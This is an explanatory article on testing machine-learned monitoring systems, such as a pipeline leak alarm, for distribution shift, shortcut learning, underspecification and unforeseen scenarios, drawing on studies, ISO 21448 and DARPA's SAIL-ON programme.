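# Testing AI monitoring systems for situations their developers did not anticipate

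## What a monitoring system does and why its test score may not carry over

A monitoring system reads a stream of data and raises an alarm when the data suggest that a specified event is happening or about to happen. A smoke detector follows a rule that an engineer wrote. In a learned monitoring system, machine learning derives the rule from past records. Developers have built such systems to look for leaks in pipelines, damage in bridges and intrusions into computer networks. These events are rare, so the records hold few examples of them. They are also costly, so the people who depend on the alarm want it to work even on days unlike any in the records. The standard way of testing a learned system gives little information about such days, because of how developers build and score the system.

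Developers start from past cases. Each case has an input X (say, an hour of pressure and flow readings) and a label Y for what was happening (leak or no leak). A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A close match on those cases proves little, since a flexible enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some cases back as a test set, run the finished model on them and count the mistakes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) justifies this method by explaining that, for a model that no longer changes, the error rate on unseen cases is an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the whole population they came from. The typical gap between the two rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases. The textbook also warns that teams tend to use the same test set repeatedly, after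 which it no longer counts as unseen.

This justification assumes that training, test and future cases are all drawn independently from a single source, which statisticians write as a probability distribution P(X, Y). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as the failure of this assumption: the data a model receives in use follow a different distribution from the data used to develop it. More test cases from the original source do not solve this problem, because even a million test hours from the wrong pipeline would only give a precise estimate of the model's performance on that pipeline.

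An invented company has two oil pipelines and twenty years of records from both, about 350,000 hours in all, with 35 leaks. If each leak counts only in the hour it began, about one hour in 10,000 has a leak. The company's engineers train a model that scores every hour of sensor readings, and an alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. There are too few leaks for a separate test set, so the engineers hold out each leak in turn, train on the rest of the data, and check whether the model catches the held-out leak. The resulting models catch 32 of the 35 leaks and raise an alarm in 1% of the hours without a leak. The company now wants to install the alarm on a third pipeline.

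The system's sensitivity, the share of real events for which it raises an alarm, was 32/35, or 91%. Its false alarm rate, the share of event-free cases in which it raises an alarm, was 1%. Both look respectable, but the training data included other hours from the same pipelines as the held-out leaks, with the same pumps and sensors.

### How many alarms are real

A controller who hears the alarm needs a third measure, the positive predictive value: the share of alarms that correspond to a real event. It depends on the two measures above and on p, the share of hours in which a leak occurs (the base rate). By Bayes' rule,

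positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)).

For the invented company, real alarms contribute 0.91 × 0.0001 = 0.000091 and false alarms contribute 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999. The positive predictive value is therefore 0.000091 / 0.01009, or about 0.9%. Counting the alarms in the records gives the same answer, with 32 real alarms and about 3,500 false ones. Each pipeline has a false alarm about every 100 hours, or a little over four days, and a leak about every fourteen months.

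The alarm is still worth something. After it sounds, a leak is ninety times as likely as before, and if the company has a cheap second check, such as another set of sensors, that may be enough. But improving the sensitivity would hardly change the picture. With all 35 leaks caught, the positive predictive value would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. The false alarm rate matters far more, as does the base rate, over which the developers have no control. With sensitivity at 91%, the positive predictive value comes out as follows:

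| Frequency of leaks | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour in 1,000 | 8.3% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 hour in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 48% |
| 1 hour in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument for computer security. It assumes a small site that each day logs a million records and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson also believed, but did not show by experiment, that the security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if few were real.

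Raising the threshold is the obvious way to reduce false alarms, but it also makes the system miss more real targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), an analysis of mass surveillance, shows that false alarms fall very quickly as the threshold rises, but that past a certain point the missed targets offset some of the gain.

Wrongly dismissing an alarm can be expensive. At 4:10 p.m. on October 1, 2021, controllers of an underwater oil pipeline off Huntington Beach, California, received the first of a series of leak alarms. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release*, they shut down and restarted the line seven times over the next 13 hours while investigating the alarms, and did not shut it down for good until 6:04 the next morning. They had incorrectly decided that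 the alarms were false. An estimated 588 barrels leaked, and the damage came to about $160 million. The NTSB lists the case alongside a 2010 spill of 843,000 gallons in Marshall, Michigan, where controllers also misread their data and alarms. Neither case proves that earlier false alarms had made the controllers distrust later ones.

### How the third pipeline can differ from the first two

This arithmetic assumes the 91% and the 1%, which may not hold on another pipeline. A laboratory experiment gives some idea of how much such figures can worsen under new conditions. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a leak detector for pipes that carry water and air together, for which an earlier paper had reported 100% accuracy. The detector uses a few seconds of pressure data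 to decide between no leak, one hole and two holes. The data cover fifteen flow conditions, which combine three gas speeds with five liquid speeds. When the researchers tested the model on the later part of every recording, after training it on data from every condition, accuracy was 93.3%. When they instead removed one whole condition at a time from training and tested on that condition, accuracy fell to 62.6%, and to 59.1% once they also removed the flow speeds from the model's inputs. In that last setting, the false alarm rate was 34.1%, and the detector missed 10.2% of the leak cases.

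These percentages say nothing direct about a working pipeline. They come from a single six-metre pipe, with one 30-second recording for each condition and leak state. The drop itself is harder to dismiss, since none of the nine types of model tried did better than 61.6% on unseen conditions. (Two of them, at 59.1% and 58.4%, had false alarm rates of 34.1% and 16.4%, so models that score alike can behave quite differently.)

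Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), has changed. This distribution can be factored as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given the input and P(X|Y) is the probability of an input given the label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the third pipeline might run at a higher pressure than the other two. A given pattern of readings would be as likely to mean a leak as before, but the model has learned this relation only for patterns in its training data, so its output for other patterns is a guess. *MGSB* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learned from pipes with small bubbles in the liquid. It does poorly when the gas gathers into large pockets, or slugs, because these cause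 pressure surges about ten times as large as the signal of a leak. Statisticians can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, in proportion to how much more common such inputs have become. This correction does not work if the old records contain no cases at the new pressure.

In label shift, the frequency of events, P(Y), changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose the third pipeline is newer and leaks a tenth as often, but its leaks and quiet hours look just like those of the older pipelines. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate then carry over, because each describes the system's behaviour given the label. But the positive predictive value falls from 0.9% to 0.09%, so the company would see about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

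In concept shift, the relation between inputs and events, P(Y|X), changes. For example, a certain short dip in pressure might have occurred about once a month on the old pipelines, sometimes because of a leak. On the third pipeline the same dip occurs about once a month, but it always comes from a crew opening a branch valve. Leaks there cause no dip because a controller speeds up the pump to hold the pressure, so the readings look like those of an ordinary busy hour. Someone comparing readings from the old and new pipelines could find the same patterns equally often and conclude that nothing had changed.

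This can happen because the readings leave out something the event depends on. Let Z be the missing factor (here, the valve and the pump controller). Then P(Y|X) is an average over the possible values of Z, Σ P(Y|X, z) × P(z|X), and if Z behaves differently in the new place, the average changes even if P(X) does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the inputs alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows more generally that a model's accuracy cannot be estimated from new unlabelled data without some assumption about the kind of shift. For the company, this means someone has to go and check whether the pipe is leaking.

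Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured the effects of label shift and concept shift on classifiers that sort users' requests by intent and answer only when confident. The default target was for 90% of answers to be right. Under label shift, when requests that fitted none of the known intents grew to 30% of the traffic, the share of right answers fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the new frequencies, if they were known exactly, raised it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Under concept shift, the inputs stayed the same while the right answers changed, so the inputs alone gave no basis for a correction. Recalibrating on newly labelled cases restored accuracy after a 5% shift, but the system gave roughly half as many answers, and after a 10% shift it declined to answer anything. Across 2,000 probes, monitoring detected a 2.5% shift only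 11.3% of the time. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learned model.

### What "unforeseen" can mean

The three forms of shift describe how the data has changed, but not how predictable the change was. The word "unforeseen" covers situations that a tester has to treat quite differently from one another.

An event may be of a known kind but more or less severe than any on record. The company has records of 35 leaks, and the next one may be larger than any of them, or slower. Engineers know what a leak is and which readings it affects, so they can at least say in which direction the new case differs from the recorded ones. A bigger leak is not necessarily easier to catch. If a rupture drives the pressure gauge to the bottom of its range, the readings the model receives may look more like those from a broken gauge.

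A model can also fail when each factor is familiar and only the combination is new. The records may contain many cold nights, many pump restarts and several leaks, but no leak during a restart on a cold night. The laboratory conditions that Suleiman and colleagues withheld were of this kind. The training data included every gas speed and every liquid speed, but never the withheld pair. In two of the fifteen conditions, the model's accuracy was 33.3%, the same as guessing among three answers. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten factors with three levels each already make 59,049. A tester can still list them because the factors are known.

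The hardest case is a kind of event that nobody has thought of. Any example we could name now would already have been anticipated, but a past surprise can illustrate the problem. Suppose thieves had once tapped the company's pipeline and pumped in water to keep the pressure up, before anyone in the business had thought of such a thing. The engineers' list of factors would not have covered it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the appearance of a new class as a form of label shift, but reweighting cannot correct for it because the old data contain no examples of that class. An alarm that can report only "leak" or "no leak" will classify the theft as one or the other, largely by luck.

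The usefulness of a test score also depends on how often the system will perform the task. The pipeline alarm scores about 8,760 hours a year, which is often enough for the company to use the error rate to decide how many controllers to employ. The company can also check the rate quickly. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it should expect about seven false alarms in the first month, so if forty arrive, something on the third pipeline is different. Checking sensitivity takes much longer. At the old frequency of leaks, the third pipeline would have eight or nine in ten years, and the company might replace the system before seeing enough leaks to notice a decline in sensitivity.

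An error rate is harder to apply to a one-off decision. Suppose a hurricane stronger than any on record is approaching, the alarm is silent, and the manager must decide whether to keep pumping. An error rate describes a class of cases, and this hour belongs to several: all hours, hours in a storm, and hours in a storm this strong. The records give a reliable rate for all hours, a less reliable one for storm hours, and none for hours in a storm this strong, which is the rate the manager needs. The outcome will also reveal little about the alarm if the pipe holds, because a good alarm and a useless one would both have been silent.

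## Checking what the model has learned

If the company can't get an error rate from its records, it can still find out which features of the readings set off the alarm. A model can score well in different ways, some of which work only on the pipelines that supplied the training data.

Suppose the gauges on the two old pipelines normally send one reading a minute, and controllers switch them to one a second when something looks odd. The controllers did this in 32 of the 35 hours in which a leak began and in 1% of the other hours. A model could learn to compare the oil entering the pipe with the oil leaving it, or it could instead learn that frequent readings mean a leak. The second rule would reach 91% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate without any information about oil. The overall score from holding out one leak at a time does not reveal that a model is using this rule, because the held-out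 leak usually comes with frequent readings too. On the third pipeline, the gauges always send a reading every second, so a model using this rule would sound the alarm continuously.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as a model's reliance on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended relation, so that the model fails when the cue disappears or reverses. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data, which a model may or may not use. The company's records contain a spurious correlation between reading rate and leaks, and its engineers have to find out whether the model uses it.

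### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It occurs when many models fit the training data and the ordinary test set equally well but behave differently on other data. Earlier researchers had noticed that one dataset can support many equally good models, and this paper showed how underspecification affects working systems when the data change.

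They illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But the model predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and about 40% in the second. Someone who fits the model to early counts alone can get either answer, depending on where the fitting procedure starts.

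Training a neural network involves similar arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the network's random starting values. D'Amour and colleagues retrained several systems, changing little or nothing except the seed. They confirmed that the models scored about the same on the ordinary test, then ran them on shifted data.

One of these systems looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions from the same pretrained network, which differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Their accuracy varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set of 3,712 images. A statistical test that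 allowed for the spread small samples produce by chance gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Two of the versions also gave nearly identical risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but markedly different ones for the new one. A similar experiment with ten skin-disease models gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one skin type (p = 0.03, 798 images), a result the researchers call exploratory.

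If the new camera had only produced harder images, all ten versions should have got worse by a similar amount. The differences between them point to underspecification. In such cases, a better model with the same test score exists, and developers may be able to get it by adding a constraint to training, without reducing ordinary accuracy. Some shortcuts have another cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. Dermatologists often draw ink marks around suspicious lesions, so in old records the ink does help to predict cancer. A model that doesn't use the ink will score worse on the ordinary test, and retraining with another seed will probably produce another model that uses it.

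### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

An older study of chest X-rays shows how much a shortcut can inflate a test score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from these two institutions, but 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

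Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from is enough to rank the patients fairly well. Zech and colleagues calculated that this ranking gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites. When the researchers scored the pneumonia detector within each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital is no help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

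They then varied the strength of the cue by changing how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. Each of five training cohorts contained 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the patients in every cohort had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
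| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the cue got stronger, the model did better on familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlapped. The original model, trained on all the data from both hospitals, still did better in Indiana than models trained on only one of them (0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725), though these intervals also overlapped. Pooling the hospitals therefore made the test score misleading, but it may not have made the detector worse.

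### Large pretrained models

Since then, developers have increasingly started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, and adapted them to particular tasks. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that local shortcuts persist despite the broader training data. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models for microscope images of tissue and found that all ten strongly encoded the medical centre that had prepared the slide. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that such encoding alone does not prove that a model's predictions depend on the centre. The pathology study also provided better evidence of a shortcut by tracing mistakes about cancer type to images of other cancers from the same centre.

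Kömen and colleagues later compared the robustness of 20 such models, using a score that reflects how far biological features outweigh features of the medical centre in a model's internal representation. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Developers can improve the score when they know which cue to target. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training to make models less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners raised the score of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366.

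General-purpose models also rely on shortcuts. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the medical image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers withheld the images and also replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5 fell to 20%. The original wrong options had apparently helped it find the right one. Memorised questions may explain part of this result. These models are no longer the newest, and Gu and colleagues found that performance improved from one generation to the next even under their stricter tests. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that text classifiers built on large language models were 8.4 points less accurate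 on unfamiliar datasets, and that seven standard corrections failed to close the gap.

### When a good test score carries over

Models with better test scores often do better elsewhere too, and when they do, the problems above matter much less. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of models on familiar and shifted data, including everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. Accuracy on the familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on the shifted data, across different model designs, training set sizes and training times.

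Broader training data also help. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, a standard image classifier recognised 25.9% of objects photographed in unusual settings. A larger network, pretrained on many more images, recognised 52.0%, though the network's size may account for part of the gain. Among the 20 pathology models, those trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69).

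The findings of Miller and D'Amour are compatible because Miller and colleagues found a correlation across models of very different quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly the same test score. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the standard image classifier. The copies' accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and showed no clear relation to the ordinary score. A much lower test score is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but test scores give little help in choosing between two models that score alike.

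The correlation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a set of tissue slides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averages conceal many more exceptions. They searched standard shifted test sets for groups of cases on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's computer science department (EECS), reports that chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Searching through thousands of models will turn up some exceptions by chance, but chance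 is unlikely to explain them all, because the researchers set aside cases that were merely difficult and the groups they found had recognisable features in common.

If a model was pretrained on a vast collection, even a test meant to differ from its training data may contain familiar material. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests this may be one reason CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and text, scores highly on standard tests of this kind. Nearly all the evidence for the correlation also comes from image classification with plenty of examples of every class, which is very different from training an alarm on 35 leaks.

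### Four checks for the leak alarm

The company's engineers can begin by training ten models with different seeds and confirming that all ten do about equally well on the ordinary test. They then compare the models on shifted data, for example by training on one pipeline and testing on the other. Suppose the models all catch about nine in ten leaks on the familiar pipeline, but on the other one the best catches nine in ten and the worst only half. The engineers should worry even if the average looks acceptable, because the company will install only one model and they can't tell from the ordinary test whether it is a good one. The original figure of 32 leaks in 35 has a related weakness, because it came from 35 models, each trained without one of the leaks, and the company will install a different model. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating such results as statements about individual models,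 so the engineers should also run every check they can on the one they intend to use.

Agreement between the ten models would be less informative than it looks. If reading rate predicts leaks better than anything else in the records, all ten may have learned to rely on it. Changing the seed also produces only a few of the models that could result from the same data.

The engineers therefore need to alter the suspected cue and see whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a hospital alarm that predicts every six hours whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within two days. Doctors often order extra blood tests, sometimes at unusual hours, for patients who already worry them, so the timing and choice of tests may reveal the doctors' suspicions. The researchers trained 15 versions of the alarm that scored similarly on ordinary data. They then shifted the recorded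 times and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing the injury. The versions performed worse, and their scores became less similar. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, many decisions changed, mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary data, so the alarm did not need that cue.

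For the leak alarm, the engineers could thin the frequent readings to one a minute. If the alarms then stop, the cause may be the lower reading rate or the loss of information about short dips in pressure. To tell which, the engineers can repeat each of those readings sixty times, so that the gauge still appears to report every second. If the model raises the alarm on the repeated readings but not on the thinned ones, it is responding to the reading rate, because both versions contain the same pressure information.

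A model that passes this test may still depend on a cue that nobody suspected. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) lists known shortcuts in medical images, including scanner types, ink marks and chest drains, and notes that networks can also use cues people cannot easily see. Removing one visible cue may leave others in place. In the study by Zech and colleagues, technicians' metal markers helped identify the hospital, but on average about 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it.

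Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives a way to look for affected cases without first identifying the misleading cue. The idea is that a network learns one shared rule for cases that fit the shortcut but must learn the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for the exceptions are fragile. Kumar applies the same small disturbance to every training input and notes which predictions flip. On a standard set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading cue, giving more weight to the flagged cases raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 57.3% to 80.8%. The method needs exceptions to the shortcut, and the company has only three leaks without frequent readings. Tools that inspect a network's internal features are not yet a substitute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that one popular kind, the sparse autoencoder,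 often fails on out-of-distribution data.

The third check is to break the results down by site and subgroup, such as pipeline, season, pump state and reading rate. If the three leaks that the alarm missed are exactly the three without frequent readings, that is a strong warning that the model may be using frequent readings as a shortcut. If the misses were random, this match would occur about once in 6,500 times. It would not prove a shortcut, because a leak too slow for the controllers to notice may be hard for any detector to catch, but the engineers would know which cue to alter.

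Catching all three leaks would be weak evidence in the model's favour. An alarm that catches only half of such leaks would catch all three one time in eight. Trying many models and keeping the one that does best on a tiny subgroup makes a lucky result more likely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that small validation groups led researchers to overestimate how well corrected models would do on new data. A model checked against only two minority cases could pass by luck.

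Finally, the engineers should compare the model with simple rules, including one that uses only the suspected cue, as Zech and colleagues did when they ranked patients by hospital. Here, a rule that raises the alarm whenever readings are frequent catches 32 of 35 leaks with a 1% false alarm rate, the same as the learned model. The test score therefore gives no evidence that the model has learned anything about oil. Even a model that beat the rule could still rely heavily on the cue. The pneumonia detector scored 0.931, well above the 0.861 from hospital alone, but much of its score still depended on the hospital.

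A second rule should be based on physics, such as raising an alarm when more oil enters the pipe than leaves it. If this rule keeps working on shifted data while the learned model does worse, the company has little reason to prefer the model. The physical rule has weaknesses too. It can raise a false alarm when a pump restarts, because oil packs into the line as the pressure rises, and for a while more enters than leaves. But an engineer can predict this before the rule is switched on and add pump restarts to the conditions that need testing.

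## Listing and generating test conditions, and estimating what the list omits

A list of test conditions should start from a written description of the system's operating conditions, meaning where, when and on what inputs it should work. Vehicle engineers call this description the operational design domain. Without it, nobody can say whether a leak alarm that misses a leak at very high pressure is defective or is being misused.

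### Writing down the operating conditions

The company's engineers can write the description one factor at a time, comparing the range in their records with the range they expect on the third pipeline. Suppose they end up with this:

| Factor | Old pipelines | Third pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 20 to 60 bar | 20 to 75 bar |
| Air temperature | −10 to 35 °C | −25 to 30 °C |
| Gauge readings | Usually one a minute | Always one a second |
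| Pump restarts | 1% of hours | 1% of hours |
| Branch valve | None | Opens about once a month |

The records contain no pressures above 60 bar, no temperatures below −10 °C and no branch valve, so these conditions need tests first. Frequent readings occur in only 1% of the leak-free hours in the records, so the table needs to show how often each condition occurs as well as the range of values.

For each factor, the engineers then choose a typical value, the two ends of the range, and a value just past each end to test. The description also has to state what should happen outside the range. Above 75 bar, for instance, the alarm might display "not covered", and a controller would monitor the line manually. A test at 80 bar passes if that message appears.

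A value outside the range developers expected doesn't always matter. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program whose model of the world limits missiles to 50 km. A missile that flies 51 km is new to the program but probably makes no difference, so it may count as a "nuisance novelty". A larger increase can lead to lost aircraft. In the paper's simulated mission, a program sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store defended by missiles. When the missiles' range grows, the program fails to recognise the change and keeps sending aircraft, which are shot down.

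Chadwick and colleagues propose testing missile range at three levels of difficulty, with normal distributions centred on 50, 55 and 60 km and standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. These distributions overlap, so a "medium" range would be shorter than an "easy" one about 6% of the time. The team first used fixed values, which avoid this problem. The company could likewise test leaks at 65, 70 and 75 bar. Testing at all three pressures would show roughly where the alarm starts to fail, whereas a single test at 75 bar would show only that it fails at or below that pressure.

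Testing one factor at a time misses failures that need a combination, but there are usually far too many combinations to test them all. A common compromise is to choose tests that include every pair of levels from different factors at least once. For ten factors with three levels each, fifteen tests are enough. But any three factors have 27 combinations of levels, and fifteen tests can include at most fifteen, so a leak during a pump restart on a cold night might never be tested. Engineers who suspect a particular three-way combination have to add it themselves. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists vehicle-testing methods that sample the values of individual parameters, and others that sample interactions between features.

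The engineers also need to know how often a combination occurs, and multiplying the frequencies of its parts can give the wrong answer. Suppose pumps restart in 1% of hours and 5% of hours are very cold. If the two are independent, they coincide in 0.05% of hours, or about four hours a year. But if half of all restarts happen in very cold hours, they coincide in 0.5% of hours, or about 44 hours a year. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, requires engineers to allow for this kind of dependence when they argue that a risk is low.

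### Known and unknown hazards

ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers dangers that come from a car's design when nothing has broken, for example when the car fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. ISO notes that such problems are particularly relevant to machine learning. A separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics.

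ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The 2019 version used "safe" and "unsafe", according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the system. Fog is hazardous for a car that drives too fast in it, but not for one that slows down.

For the leak alarm, a leak at normal pressure is known and not hazardous if the alarm catches it. A leak during a pump restart is known and hazardous if the engineers have found that the alarm misses it. Thieves who pump water into the line to hide what they take are an unknown hazard until somebody thinks of them or catches them. The alarm would handle other unknown scenarios correctly, and the company might never hear about these because nothing would go wrong.

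Testing should shrink the set of unknown hazards step by step. Once engineers discover a scenario, they can change the system to handle it, restrict the operating conditions to exclude it, or show that it is rare enough to meet a target set in advance. After learning about the theft, the company might install a sensor that detects water in the oil. For scenarios that remain undiscovered, the standard calls for statistical evidence that the risk is low. Its methods include varying scenario parameters, systematically or at random, to look for new failures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also lists exploration on real roads and long-term testing with fleets of vehicles among the recommended methods.

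Discovering a scenario may not reduce the risk by much. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of each category represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Suppose undiscovered causes produce one leak every five years. If there are two such causes, each responsible for a leak every ten years, finding and fixing one halves the risk. If there are a thousand, each responsible for a leak every 5,000 years, fixing one lowers the risk by 0.1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when many rare triggers make up much of the risk (a heavy tail), finding enough of them may be too expensive, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring the size of the hazardous set.

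A situation can be known even if it is absent from the training data. The company knows that the third pipeline will run at 75 bar, although its records contain no hours at that pressure. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) comes close to equating "unknown" with "absent from the training data" when it gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of unknown unsafe scenarios, and inputs outside the operating conditions as an example of known ones. But the thieves could strike at a pressure and temperature well within the operating conditions.

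### Asking people outside the development team

People who build a system tend to list the conditions they built it for. Accident records can supply conditions they left out, and ISO 21448 recommends these records as one source of scenarios. Near misses are more common than accidents. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe how recorders in automated cars can capture when an emergency system reacts, the driver unexpectedly takes over, or the car has to enter a safe state. On a pipeline, the equivalent might be an hour when controllers shut the line down although no alarm had sounded.

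Other companies' accidents are also a source of test conditions. The anchor strike off Huntington Beach would suggest a new cause of leaks to a company whose pipelines had never crossed a harbour, as well as the need to test how controllers respond to a real alarm.

Records leave out whatever nobody noticed or wrote down, so the engineers should also talk to controllers, valve crews and outside specialists. The hazard and operability study, a long-established method from the chemical industry, gives these conversations some structure. The group takes each quantity and applies a fixed set of words to it, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "More pressure" is already on the company's list, but "reverse flow" might remind someone on a valve crew of the night a pump failed and oil ran back down the hill.

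A more demanding approach is to have a separate team write the surprises and keep them secret from the builders. The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried this on a large scale. Its call for research proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised researchers for testing their systems on novelties they had created themselves. It defined novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme ran until 2023, with ten teams designing AI programs and six evaluating them. A firewall separated the designers from the evaluators, who built novelty generators for tasks such as Monopoly, Minecraft and image recognition.

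The programme sorted novelties into eight types. The chess examples below come from Holder and colleagues, and the pipeline examples are invented.

| What is new | In chess | On a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A gauge of an unfamiliar make |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | Thieves tap the line |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Crews close valves more slowly |
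| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | Two gauges swap places |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the player a piece too | Closing one valve stops a distant pump |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | The whole line carries thicker oil |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | Controllers try to save power instead of keeping the flow steady |
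| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | Wax plugs a leak, which reopens days later |

Each trial began with ordinary cases. At some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without telling the program, and kept it in place. They measured how often the program reported the change only after it happened, how many cases passed between the change and the report, and how often the program raised a false alarm before the change.

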